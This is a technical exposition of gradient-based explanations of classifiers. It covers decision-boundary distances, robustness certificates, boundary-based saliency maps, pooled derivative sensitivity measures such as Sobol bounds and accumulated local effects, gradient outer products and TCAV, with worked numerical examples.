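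Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2024), in *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps*, used DeepFool to estimate how far inputs were from the nearest decision boundary of a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. The network was almost uniformly confident except close to the boundaries, but inputs with similar confidence were at very different distances from them. Whole areas of input space were close to a boundary. When Machado and colleagues added ten mislabelled samples from one such area to the 5,000 training samples and retrained the network, its decision regions changed visibly.

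In the small classifier, a point with a more confident prediction can be closer to the decision boundary. At (3, 1), the probability of the predicted class is 0.998 and the boundary is 1.22 away. At A, the probability is lower, 0.98, but the boundary is further away, at 1.94. This is because the probability depends only on the margin, while the distance also depends on how steeply the margin falls.

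### The choice of norm and units

The estimate so far measures a step by its Euclidean length, but a user may care more about the largest change to any one feature, or about the total of all the changes. Each measure of length, or norm, has its own linear estimate. If no feature may change by more than ε, the best step changes every feature by ε in the helpful direction, and the margin falls by ε times the sum of the absolute scores. If the absolute changes may add up to at most ε, the best step spends all of it on the feature with the largest absolute score. At B, where the margin is 3 and the scores are 2 and 1 in absolute value, the results are:

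| Size of a step | Margin divided by | Estimate at B | Change in (x1, x2) | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | length of the gradient | 1.34 | (1.2, 0.6) | 0.97 |
| Largest single change | sum of absolute scores | 1.00 | (1, 1) | 0.79 |
| Sum of absolute changes | largest absolute score | 1.50 | (1.5, 0) | 1.00 |

The same gradient thus leads to three different recommendations: change x1 twice as much as x2, change both equally, or leave x2 alone.

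Changing a feature's units has a larger effect. If x1 is a length in metres and the user converts it to centimetres, the gradient of z at B changes from (2, 1) to (0.02, 1). The estimated Euclidean distance becomes 3.00, and the step becomes 0.06 centimetres in x1 and 3.00 in x2, so x1 goes from accounting for most of the step to almost none of it.

The true nearest boundary point moves in the same way, to about (100.06, 3.00), so better extrapolation would not remove the problem. "Nearest" is undefined until the user decides how much of one feature is equivalent to a given amount of another. A common convention is to divide every feature by its standard deviation. This treats a typical difference in age as equivalent to a typical difference in income, which may not suit every application.

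### Boundaries of ReLU networks

In a ReLU network the margin is linear inside each linear piece, so a decision boundary consists of flat segments that meet at the edges of the pieces. If a segment crosses the piece containing the input, the gradient of the margin is perpendicular to that segment. Otherwise, the gradient is perpendicular only to the surface where the piece's formula would reach 0 if it held everywhere. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) describes such a surface as the extension of a boundary segment that lies elsewhere.

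A network with two hidden units shows how misleading the extension can be:

n(x1, x2) = 3·max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, 2 − x2) − 2

At (0, 0) its logit is −4 and its gradient is (0, 1), the same as for z at A, so the linear estimate is again 4 along x2. But the second unit switches off when x2 reaches 2, after which raising x2 has no effect. With x1 at 0, the logit never rises above −2, so changing x2 alone cannot make the label positive. The nearest boundary point is (2.1, 0.7), 2.21 away and mostly along x1.

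Comparing the on–off patterns at the two ends of the estimated step detects this failure, because the second unit is on at (0, 0) and off at (0, 4). If the patterns match, the step ends on the boundary, though a boundary segment in another piece may still be nearer. Lee and colleagues compute a certified radius within which no unit switches. If the linear estimate is shorter than this radius, no other segment is nearer and the estimate is exact. If it is longer, the label still can't change within the radius, which is 1 for the network n at (0, 0).

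Wang and colleagues see evidence that, in real networks, the gradient at a sample often does not point to the nearest segment of the decision boundary. Attacks that recompute the gradient after each small step typically work better than the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which takes a single step based on the original gradient. Recomputing would bring little benefit if the original gradient usually pointed to the nearest segment.

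It is possible to write down a linear piece completely. The method OpenBox, which Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, propose, replaces each hidden unit by the linear function r·s + t that it currently applies to its input s. For a ReLU unit, t is 0 and r is 1 or 0, depending on whether the unit is on. Substituting these functions layer by layer reduces the whole network to

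logits = Ŵx + b̂

where Ŵ is a table of weights and b̂ a list of constants. In the network n at (0, 0), the first unit is off and the second is on, which leaves −(2 − x2) − 2 = x2 − 4.

The rows of Ŵ are the gradients of the logits, so OpenBox gives the same scores as backpropagation. It also gives the constant and, more importantly, the inequalities that define the piece, here x1 < 1 and x2 < 2. A reader who saw only the formula x2 − 4 would mistake the line x2 = 4 for the boundary.

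Chu and colleagues call the result exact because the linear classifier matches the network throughout the piece, and consistent because all inputs in a piece get the same explanation. This consistency holds only within a piece, because the gradient can jump at its edge. Listing every piece of a large network is also impractical, since N ReLU units allow up to 2^N combinations of on and off.

### Moving digits along their explanation vectors

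The experiment by Baehrens and colleagues with handwritten twos and eights, mentioned earlier, tests whether following the gradient changes the label. They trained the SVM on 47 twos and 53 eights from the USPS data set, and it misclassified 5 of 100 test digits. For each digit they computed one explanation vector from their Parzen-window approximation, then took equal steps in that direction, without recomputing the vector, to generate a series of artificial digits.

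The vectors added missing strokes to some twos and removed strokes that an eight doesn't have. One training example labeled "two" was actually a dash included by mistake, but its vector still showed what to add and remove to produce an eight. However, several twos in the test set did not become eights, and some eights did not become twos.

Baehrens and colleagues suggest that the failures among the eights were digits deep inside the cloud of eights, which fits the results for the small classifiers. A fixed direction is most reliable near the boundary, as at C, and can fail completely further away, as for the network n at (0, 0). Recomputing the gradient after each step might have worked for some of the digits, but it would not help with n, whose gradient becomes (0, 0) once x2 exceeds 2.

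The experiment is an illustration with selected digits and does not include a count of how many changed label. Taking the direction from the approximation rather than the SVM adds another source of error. The two agree closely on real digits, but that is little evidence that they agree on the artificial digits in between.

### Taking the gradient at the boundary

The gradient at the input may not describe the nearest decision boundary. One remedy is to find the nearest point on that boundary and take the gradient there. Wang and colleagues develop this idea and use it to explain why saliency maps of robust models look clearer than those of standard models.

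Their Proposition 1 states when the two gradients are similar. Suppose that the gradient changes by at most λ times the distance moved, within a ball around x that contains the nearest boundary point x'. Then

|n − ∇f(x)| ≤ λ·|x − x'|

where n is the normal vector of the boundary at x'. A normal vector can have any length, and the inequality holds only if n is the unscaled gradient at x', as the proof assumes. For the linear logit 10·x1 − 20, for instance, λ is 0, but the gradient (10, 0) differs from the normal vector of length 1, (1, 0), by 9.

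Whether the gradient is normal to the boundary also depends on which output is differentiated. Wang and colleagues differentiate the logit of the predicted class, but the boundary lies where two logits are equal, so its normal is the gradient of their difference, the margin. Adding the same term to both logits, such as 5·x1 in the earlier example, changes each logit's gradient but not the boundary. Proposition 1 is correct if f is the margin.

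For z, λ is 2, so the bound at A is 2 × 1.94 = 3.87. The gradient at the nearest boundary point is (3.74, 1), which differs from the gradient at A by 3.74. Both the bound and the actual difference are far larger than the length of the gradient at A, which is 1. The proposition therefore supports the plain gradient only where λ times the distance to the boundary is small compared with the length of the gradient.

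Theorem 1 is about smoothing a network with a single ReLU unit, max(0, w · x), by averaging its output over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. According to the theorem, the difference between the averaged network's gradients at x and x' shrinks in proportion to 1/σ. The published proof has a gap because it replaces the distance |x − x'| with a radius within which the label can't change. That radius is a lower bound on the distance, but the argument needs an upper bound.

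A direct calculation leads to the same conclusion. The gradient of the averaged unit is w·Φ(s/σ), where s is the signed distance to the surface on which the unit switches and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gradient changes by at most |w|·|x − x'|/(σ√(2π)) between points x and x', so doubling σ halves the bound for two points a fixed distance apart.

Wang and colleagues propose two scores based on the boundary:

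- The boundary-based saliency map (BSM) is the gradient at the nearest boundary point.
- Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) is Integrated Gradients with the nearest boundary point as the baseline.

At A the BSM is (3.74, 1) or (−3.74, 1), depending on which of the two nearest boundary points the user finds, so it shows that x1 matters but not the sign of its effect. BIG gives (−3.5, −0.5) for either point. These scores add up to −4, the logit at A, because the logit is 0 at the baseline. Seven eighths of that total goes to x1, which the plain gradient scores as 0.

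### Evidence from image networks

Wang and colleagues tested whether robust training brings the plain gradient closer to the BSM, using ResNet50 networks and 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet images. The average Euclidean distance between the two was 8.48 in the standard model and 0.41 in a robust model trained against changes of Euclidean length 3. It was 1.61 and 2.25 in two models trained with limits on the largest change to any pixel. On CIFAR-10, robust training reduced the distance from 59.9 to 1.23.

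These are distances between unscaled gradients, so they depend on the gradients' lengths as well as on the angle between them. Two gradients of length L at an angle θ are 2L·sin(θ/2) apart. If robust training made every gradient 20 times shorter without changing any angle, these distances would still shrink by a factor of 20, which is about the reduction observed.

Shorter gradients probably explain at least part of the result. The average distance to the nearest boundary point the search found was 0.55 in the standard model and 2.62 in the robust one. If the average margins were similar, the margin must fall almost five times more slowly toward the boundary in the robust model. Comparing only the gradients' directions would show how much of the improvement comes from better alignment.

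The search itself adds uncertainty. It combines three attack algorithms and keeps the nearest point with a different label, but on the standard ImageNet model it found such a point for only 72.1% of images. For the others, it returned the last point of a failed search. The result can also depend heavily on the choice of attack. On the standard CIFAR-10 model, the average distance was 0.41 with one type of attack and fell to 0.12 when a second was added, which means the first attack often returned points much farther away than the nearest one.

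Wang and colleagues then tested whether boundary-based scores are better at locating the object in an image. They used several measures to compare the scores with boxes drawn around the objects. Overlap is the number of positively scored pixels inside the box, divided by the number of pixels that are in the box, positively scored, or both. Share inside is the fraction of the total positive score that falls in the box. Positive part is the total positive score in the box divided by the sum of the absolute scores in the box.

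| Method | Overlap, standard | Share inside, standard | Positive part, standard | Overlap, robust | Share inside, robust | Positive part, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| BSM | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
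| BIG | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

On the standard model, the gradient at the nearest boundary did no better than the plain gradient, although the two vectors were far apart. This counts against the view that saliency maps improve because they resemble the normal of the nearest boundary. Wang and colleagues conclude that a single boundary segment is not enough, and that BIG does better because its path from the boundary to the input crosses several linear pieces.

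BIG has another advantage, which has little to do with finding the object. Suppose that the margin is linear between the boundary and the input, and write g for its gradient. The difference x − x' is then m·g/|g|², and the BIG score of feature i is

m·g_i² / |g|²

This can't be negative, so BIG will score most pixels as positive wherever the margin is roughly linear, both on the object and in the background, which guarantees a high positive part. Wang and colleagues themselves suspect that the choice of baseline accounts for some of the improvement on this measure. Share inside is a fairer measure, and on it BIG matches SmoothGrad for the standard model and is clearly ahead for the robust one.

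Within the standard model, images whose plain gradient was closer to the BSM also tended to have better localisation on two measures, with correlations of 0.40 for overlap and 0.46 for share inside. The correlation for positive part was −0.19. The first two figures moderately support the link with boundaries, but they have the same weakness as the main comparison, because a short gradient counts as well aligned whatever its direction.

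### What certifies a region

To guarantee that the label stays the same throughout a region, it isn't enough to know the gradient at the input. The user needs a limit on how steep the margin can become anywhere in the region. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) derive such a guarantee in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. Let G(R) be the greatest length of the margin's gradient in the ball of radius R around x. A step of length r inside the ball can reduce the margin by at most r·G(R), so the label can't change within a distance of

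min(R, m(x)/G(R))

The user may choose the R that makes this distance largest, and with several rival classes must take the smallest result. The formula resembles the linear estimate, but uses the gradient's maximum length over a ball instead of its length at one point.

Within the ball of radius R around A, the gradient (2·x1, 1) has a maximum length of √(4R² + 1). The best choice is R = 1.37, which gives a certified distance of 1.37. Another method combines the gradient at the input with a bound M on curvature. By Taylor's theorem, a step of length r reduces the margin by at most |∇m(x)|·r + M·r²/2, so the label cannot change while this is less than m(x). For z, M is 2.

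| Point | Linear estimate | Certified by gradient bound | Certified by curvature bound | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.00 | 1.37 | 1.56 | 1.94 |
| B | 1.34 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

Both certificates are shorter than the true distance at every point, as they must be. The curvature bound is tighter here but doesn't apply to ReLU networks, whose gradients are discontinuous.

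G(R) is difficult to compute. For a deep network, the easiest upper bound is the product of the largest factors by which the layers can lengthen a vector. This bound takes little computation, but it allows for the worst case in every layer at once, even if no single input produces all of these worst cases. In the network that returns the larger of two positive features, the factors are 1.62 and 1.41, so the bound is 2.29, but the gradient's length is 1 at every positive input where it exists. The certified distance is then less than half of what it could be, and each additional layer can loosen the bound further.

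Finding the nearest boundary segment exactly takes far more computation. Wang and colleagues note that this is the same problem as certifying the region exactly, and that it is NP-hard for piecewise linear models. No known algorithm solves every large problem of this kind in a reasonable time.

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the original one gives most often to copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the leading class has a probability of at least p_A under the noise and every other class at most p_B, the smoothed label can't change within a distance of

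σ/2 · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the distance is 0.64. The user has to estimate the two probabilities from many noisy copies, and the certificate says nothing about the original classifier. Like the other certificates, it is also a single number for all directions, so it doesn't identify the features that would change the label.

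### Reconstructing the region

Other methods describe the shape of the decision region around the input, using either gradients at the boundary or the exact formulas of the classifier's linear pieces.

Lemhadri, Li and Hastie (2022), in *RbX*, need only the classifier's outputs. The user supplies representative samples and defines the outputs that count as close to the present one, for instance all those on the same side of the decision boundary. RbX divides every feature by its standard deviation and then proceeds as follows:

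1. It moves each sample outside the region along a straight line towards the input, until the sample reaches the edge of the region.
2. It picks the edge point nearest to the input and estimates the gradient there from small differences in output.
3. It draws the flat surface through that point at right angles to the gradient, and discards the edge points that are not strictly on the input's side.
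4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no edge points remain or it reaches a set number of surfaces.

The surfaces enclose a polytope, a region with flat sides. Each feature's score is its escape distance, which is how far that feature alone must change for the sample to leave the polytope. A feature that the classifier ignores has an infinite escape distance.

At A, the negative region is convex, so the polytope approaches the region's shape as RbX adds surfaces around the boundary. The escape distances approach 2 for x1 and 4 for x2, so x1 ranks first. The positive region is not convex, because it contains C and (−2, 1) but not the point halfway between them. Any convex polytope that includes both points must therefore also include inputs with the wrong label.

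RbX can also detect features that matter only in combination. Lemhadri and colleagues take the function x1·x2 at (0, 0), where the gradient is (0, 0), and treat outputs between −0.5 and 0.5 as close. Changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, but RbX gives both an escape distance of about 1.4. This distance comes from the nearest points on the edge of the region of close outputs, such as (0.71, 0.71), where the flat surface x1 + x2 = 1.41 touches the region. RbX correctly identifies both features as relevant, but the distance can't be taken literally, because raising x1 alone by 1.4 would not change the output.

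*EXPLORE* (Heinrich, Krapf and Miethaner, 2024) reconstructs the decision boundaries of a ReLU network exactly in a neighbourhood of the input. It finds all the linear pieces of the network in that neighbourhood and, in each piece, solves for the points where the two highest logits are equal. The result includes every boundary nearby, whatever its direction. For networks with smooth units, it first approximates the units by piecewise linear functions, so the reconstruction is only approximate.

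Heinrich and colleagues compared EXPLORE with LIME and with ROLEX, which fits a simple model to samples between the input and the nearest training example of another class. Using networks trained on data about fetal health, loans and reoffending, they measured how often each explanation agreed with the network's label on random samples near the input. They excluded inputs with only one class nearby. LIME's agreement ranged from 28% to 69% and ROLEX's from 62% to 89%. EXPLORE necessarily scored 100% because it reproduces the network's own formulas, so the comparison is more useful for showing how badly a fitted model can miss nearby boundaries.

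A linear estimate from the gradient, for one feature and one rival class, can find a decision boundary in only one direction, even when there is one on each side of the sample. For example, the network classified one fetus in the test data as "suspect", and either lowering its baseline heart rate by 0.4 beats per minute or raising it by 9.9 would change the class. Heinrich and colleagues also calculate the probability of each class when all features vary at random by up to 10% of their ranges in either direction. For this fetus, the probabilities were 50.1% for "suspect" and 49.5% for "normal".

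The overall distances in EXPLORE still depend on units. For another fetus, Heinrich and colleagues report a distance of 3.84 to the nearest boundary. The coordinates they list show that this figure combines heartbeats per minute, contractions and percentages without rescaling them, and that most of it comes from a rise of 3.6 beats per minute in heart rate. In different units, another boundary point might be the nearest. Distances for single features, such as 0.4 beats per minute, don't have this problem.

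RbX applies more widely than EXPLORE because it works with any classifier that returns a numerical output, including decision trees. However, its polytope can cut off parts of the region or include parts of another. EXPLORE makes no such errors on ReLU networks. It took a few seconds per input on networks with five or six features, but the number of linear pieces to examine can grow very quickly with the numbers of features and hidden units. Exact reconstruction is therefore unlikely to be practical for image networks, which have thousands of features.

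For images, researchers sometimes draw a two-dimensional map of the decision regions. They arrange the data in a plane, train a second network to convert any point of the plane back into an input, and colour the point by the classifier's label for that input. Such maps can be very misleading. In *ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026), a classifier for photographs of house numbers was 95.3% accurate, but only 25.3% of the samples fell in an area of the right colour on a conventional map. Arranging the samples by their Shapley values instead of their pixels raised this to 85.4%, although it lowered the figure on two other data sets. A fragmented map may therefore reflect how the data were flattened, and distances on it are no guide to distances in the input space.

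## Pooling derivatives over many samples to describe a class or region

A gradient score applies to one input, but users often want to know how a classifier treats a whole class or region. Pooling computes the gradient at many samples and summarises each feature's scores in one statistic. Different statistics computed from the same derivatives can rank the features in opposite orders.

### Means, squares and signs

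Suppose the features of the classifier z = x1² + x2 − 4 are independent and uniform on [−3, 3]. The gradient is (2·x1, 1), so the score of x1 ranges from −6 to 6, while the score of x2 is always 1.

| Pooled score | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| Mean absolute value | 3 | 1 |
| Mean square | 12 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 3.46 | 0 |
| Share of positive scores | 0.5 | 1 |

x1 is irrelevant by the mean but 12 times as important as x2 by the mean square. Both figures are correct. The mean score is the derivative of the average logit, so a mean of 0 means that a small, equal increase of x1 in every sample would leave the average logit unchanged, even though half of the logits would rise and half would fall. Squares and absolute values prevent this cancellation but discard the direction of the effect.

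Pooling over one class doesn't solve the problem. In the positive region, x1² > 4 − x2 and 4 − x2 is at least 1, so every sample's x1 score is above 2 or below −2. The region has two symmetrical halves, so the mean score over the positive class is 0, which is not close to the score of any sample in the class. The choice of samples also affects statistics that ignore signs. The mean absolute score of x1 is 4.7 in the positive class and 2.1 in the negative class.

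Pizarroso Gonzalo recommends reading the mean and standard deviation of a feature's derivatives together. If both are near 0, the output doesn't depend on the feature. If only the standard deviation is near 0, the effect is linear. A large standard deviation indicates a nonlinear effect. He trained a small network on 2,000 samples of Y = X1² − 0.5·X2 plus noise, with a third, irrelevant feature. The means for the three features were −0.005, −0.49 and −0.003, and the standard deviations were 1.95, 0.07 and 0.03. Read this way, they correctly indicate a nonlinear effect for X1, a linear effect for X2 and no effect for the third feature.

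A large standard deviation can also come from an interaction. In f = x1·x2, the derivative with respect to x1 is x2, which varies between samples even though f is linear in x1 for any fixed x2. Plotting each sample's derivative against the feature's own value helps to distinguish an interaction from a nonlinear effect of the feature itself. For z, the points for x1 lie on a rising line, which indicates a parabola, while for x1·x2 with independent features they form a cloud.

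Rare but steep effects are another difficulty for averages. Pizarroso Gonzalo addresses it with α-curves, which plot

(mean of |score|^α)^(1/α)

against α. At α = 1 this is the mean absolute score and at α = 2 the root mean square, and as α grows it approaches the largest absolute score in the data. A curve that starts low and climbs shows that a feature has little effect on most samples but a strong one on a few. He treats a flat curve as proof of a linear effect, which is right for smooth functions. But |x1|, which a ReLU network can compute, also has a flat curve, because its slope is always 1 or −1.

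His example is Y = X1² + 2·X2 + 0.1·∛X3, with normally distributed features. The curve of X3 starts near zero and eventually rises above that of X2, so he advises keeping X3 in the model despite its low average sensitivity. That advice is doubtful here, because a steep slope matters only if it holds over a wide enough range to change the output appreciably. The slope in X3 exceeds the slope in X2 only where X3 is within about 0.002 of zero, and moving X3 from −0.001 to 0.001 changes Y by 0.02. The X3 term accounts for about 0.1% of the variance of Y.

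### Mutagenic compounds

Baehrens and colleagues' most detailed application of pooled gradients concerns mutagenicity, the ability of a chemical to cause mutations in DNA, which drug developers need to avoid. They used results from the Ames test, a standard laboratory test of mutagenicity, for 6,512 compounds, and described each compound by how often it contained each of 142 molecular substructures. They trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 compounds, half of them mutagenic, and tested it on the other 4,512. The area under the ROC curve was 84%, which means that a random mutagenic compound got a higher predicted probability of being mutagenic than a random non-mutagenic one 84% of the time.

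They then computed the gradient of the predicted probability for every test compound and drew a histogram of the scores for each substructure of interest. Chemists had already identified toxicophores, substructures that cause mutagenicity, and detoxicophores, which counteract certain toxicophores, but the classifier did not have this information. Of the ten known toxicophores among the features, nine had mostly positive scores, and all five known detoxicophores had mostly negative ones.

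Baehrens and colleagues ranked all 142 features by mean score to find out whether a chemist could have discovered these substructures from the gradients alone. Nine of the ten toxicophores came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The tenth, aromatic nitrosamine, came 81st. Very few compounds contained it, and too few of those were in the training set for the classifier to learn its effect. The five detoxicophores had a mean rank of 138, close to the lowest possible mean of 140. The general results held on ten further random splits of the data.

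Signed means work well here because most of these substructures shift the prediction in the same direction in nearly all compounds. Steroids are an exception. Epoxides, a type of toxicophore, had positive scores in almost all non-steroids containing them but scores just below zero in almost all steroids containing them. Toxicologists had described this immunity of steroids to epoxides in 1983. The mean over all compounds hides it, so a user has to pool the steroids separately to find it. Aliphatic nitrosamine showed a weaker version of the same pattern, which Baehrens and colleagues had not seen reported before, so it remains a hypothesis to test in the laboratory.

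The steroid scores may be small simply because probability gradients shrink wherever a classifier is confident. Shrinking cannot reverse a sign, so the scores' negative sign is better evidence than their size.

Baehrens and colleagues did not compare this ranking with a simpler one, such as the correlation between each count and the test result, so it is unclear how much the gradients added. They also normalised the features, which makes each score a rate per standard deviation. If 1% of compounds contain a substructure once and the rest lack it, the standard deviation is about 0.1. Adding one copy is then a step of about ten standard deviations, and a derivative may not predict the effect of such a large step well.

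### Shares of output variance

Engineers who study computer models of rivers or aircraft have long pooled derivatives to find inputs that they can safely ignore. They usually judge an input by its total Sobol index. For feature i, this is the variance of the output as feature i varies with all other features fixed, averaged over the other features and divided by the output's total variance V. The index includes the feature's interactions with others.

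For z, x1² has a variance of 7.2 and x2 has a variance of 3, so V is 10.2 and the total shares are 0.71 and 0.29. Estimating such shares for a large model can take a great many evaluations. Derivatives offer a shortcut. As Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, explain, Sobol and Kucherenko proved that a feature's mean square derivative ν_i limits its total share. For independent features, with feature i uniform on [a, b],

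total share of feature i ≤ (b − a)²/π² · ν_i/V

To prove the bound for feature i, we fix the other features and subtract the output's average over feature i, which leaves a function with mean 0. By Poincaré's inequality, the mean square of this function is at most (b − a)²/π² times the mean square of its slope, which is still ∂f/∂x_i after the subtraction. Averaging both sides over the other features and dividing by V gives the bound.

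For z, the bound for x2 is 0.36, reasonably close to the true share of 0.29. The bound for x1 is 4.29, which is useless because no share can exceed 1. It is so loose partly because z falls and then rises as x1 increases, which produces less variance than slopes of the same size would if they all had one sign.

Kucherenko and Iooss give a second bound, which multiplies each squared derivative by ½(x_i − a)(b − x_i) before averaging, so slopes near the ends of the range count less. This bound equals the true share for x2, as it does for any feature with a linear effect. For x1 it is 2.12, which is still uninformative. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) proves a general version for other weights.

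In *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012) extended the original bound to many other distributions. For a normal distribution, the factor (b − a)²/π² becomes the feature's variance, and the signed mean gives a lower bound. If both features of z are normal with mean 0 and variance 3, the share of x1 is bounded between 0 and 1.71 (its true value is 0.86), and the two bounds for x2 meet at its true share, 0.14. The scores of x1 cancel, so its lower bound is 0, which is as uninformative as an upper bound above 1.

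The bounds are more useful for ruling features out. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) calls this low-cost screening. In Kucherenko and Iooss's example of a test function with eight features, the most important feature has a share of 0.79 and a bound of 3.83, while the four least important each have a share of 0.0001 and a bound of 0.0005. A user could fix those four at typical values without knowing their shares. Backpropagation, or its equivalent for other programs, makes the screening fast because computing all the derivatives at a sample takes at most four to six times as long as computing the output.

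A feature can have a large mean square derivative and still matter little. Suppose z had a third feature, also uniform on [−3, 3], that contributed 0.01·sin(1000·x3). Its mean square derivative would be 50, the highest of the three, but it would account for only about 0.000005 of the variance. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that for highly nonlinear models the ranking by derivatives can differ greatly from the ranking by shares.

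All these figures concern the variance of the logit, but users may care more about the label. If the label is coded as 1 for positive and 0 for negative, the total shares in its variance are 0.90 for x1 and 0.38 for x2. These add up to more than 1 because each feature's effect on the label depends on the other feature, even though their effects on the logit are additive. The bound can't be applied to the label because it relies on Poincaré's inequality, which holds only for functions without jumps. The label's derivative is 0 everywhere except at the boundary, so the formula would wrongly limit both shares to 0.

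### Correlated features and accumulated local effects

Sobol shares and their bounds assume independent features, which are rare in real data. Suppose that x1 is uniform on [−2, 2] and every sample lies on the curve x2 = 1 − x1². The logit is then −3 for every sample, so neither feature accounts for any variation in the output. The mean squared derivatives are still 5.3 for x1 and 1 for x2, because each derivative measures the effect of changing one feature alone, and in this population the features change together.

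Two older kinds of plot handle correlated features badly. A partial dependence plot sets x1 to a chosen value in every sample, keeps the other features as they are, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for many values of x1. If the features are height and weight, the average can include outputs for people two metres tall who weigh 40 kilograms, a combination for which the model has no data. A marginal plot averages the outputs only over samples whose x1 is already close to the chosen value. This avoids unrealistic combinations but mixes the effects of the two features. With f = x1 + x2² and x2 nearly equal to x1, the marginal plot for x1 is close to x1 + x1², although the true effect of x1 is linear.

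Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposes accumulated local effects (ALE), a method that he later published with Jingyu Zhu. It averages derivatives at realistic samples and then adds them up along the feature:

ALE(x1) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x1 given x1 = t] dt − constant, with t running from the lowest value up to x1

The constant makes the average effect 0. For z with uniform, independent features, the average derivative at x1 = t is 2t, so the curve is x1² − 3. Averaging the derivatives over the whole range at once would not show this parabola.

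In practice, Apley divides the feature's range into intervals with equal numbers of samples. For each sample in an interval, he computes the output with x1 set to the interval's upper end and again with x1 set to its lower end, leaving the other features unchanged, and takes the difference. He averages the differences in each interval and adds up these averages from left to right. Because the method uses differences instead of exact derivatives, it also works for decision trees. It needs two evaluations per sample, however many intervals there are, while a partial dependence plot with 50 values needs 50 per sample.

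Apley tested ALE on 200 samples in which x1 and x2 were nearly equal and the true response was x1 + x2². In 50 repetitions, each with noisy responses and a newly trained small network, the ALE curves always came close to the true line and parabola. Many of the partial dependence plots were too inaccurate to be useful, because the network had to extrapolate to combinations of x1 and x2 absent from the data. The test favours ALE, since the features don't interact and each has a clear correct curve.

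When the features do interact, the ALE curve can have a shape that no sample's response follows. Take f = x1·x2, where both features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. The average derivative at x1 = t is ρt, and the ALE curve is ρ(x1² − 1)/2. (Apley omits the division by 2, which the integral requires.) With a positive correlation, the curve is U-shaped, although for any fixed x2 the output is a straight line in x1. The curve bends because it joins slopes from different samples, whose x2 tends to be negative on the left and positive on the right. The partial dependence plot is flat, which doesn't describe the samples any better. Apley finds it unclear whether either curve is meaningful by itself, and recommends looking at the interaction too.

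Correlation also affects summaries of such curves as a single number. When features are highly correlated, importance measures that ignore the correlation often give drastically different results from those that respect it, according to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025). ALE reduces the problem by moving each sample only a short distance, but even a short step moves the sample off the data if an exact equation relates the features, such as x2 = 1 − x1².

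### Pooling directions instead of features

Squaring each derivative separately discards information about which features act together. The functions x1 + x2 and x1·x2 both have mean squared derivatives of (1, 1) if the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. But the first function depends only on the sum of the features, while no single weighted sum of the features determines the second.

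The average gradient outer product retains this information. The outer product of a gradient with itself is a table in which the entry for features i and j is the product of their scores. Averaging the tables over n samples gives

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x_k)·∇f(x_k)ᵀ

The diagonal of M contains the mean squared derivatives. For x1 + x2, every entry is 1 and the leading eigenvector points along (1, 1). The other eigenvalue is 0, so raising one feature while lowering the other by the same amount never changes the output. For x1·x2, the off-diagonal entries are 0 and the two eigenvalues are equal. Each eigenvalue is the mean squared derivative along its eigenvector, so opposite gradients both add to it instead of cancelling. But an eigenvector has no sign, and M does not show whether moving along it raises or lowers the output.

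In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues propose that such tables also describe what networks learn. They claim that if W is the table of weights in a trained layer, WᵀW is proportional to the average gradient outer product with respect to that layer's input. They prove this only for special training procedures. In networks trained in the usual way on 121 classification tasks, the median correlation between the two tables was above 0.85.

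One of their examples shows how pooling can reveal an unwanted shortcut. A network trained to detect lipstick in photographs of faces was 90.79% accurate, but the diagonal of M was largest around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered the accuracy by less than 4 points, while replacing the area around the eyes where the diagonal was large lowered it by about 27 points. The two areas may not be the same size, but the difference in accuracy is large and in the unexpected direction. Pooling by pixel works for these photographs because the eyes are in roughly the same place in each. If faces appeared anywhere in the picture, averaging would mix different parts of the face together.

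Radhakrishnan and colleagues also use M to train models. Their recursive feature machine fits a model, computes M, reweights the features with it and repeats. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) lists later applications, including monitoring and steering AI models.

Pixels are seldom what people want to reason about. Kim and colleagues introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) to measure sensitivity to concepts such as "striped". The user supplies example images of the concept, as few as 30 in some experiments, along with other images for contrast. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer of the network. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the separating surface, pointing towards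 the concept. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the remaining steps as formulas. For an input x with activations a(x), the sensitivity of class k to the concept is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h_k(a(x)) · v

where h_k computes the logit of class k from the activations. The TCAV score is the share of inputs from class k for which S(x) is positive. If it is 0.9 for stripes and zebras, moving the activations slightly in the striped direction would raise the zebra logit for 90% of the zebra images.

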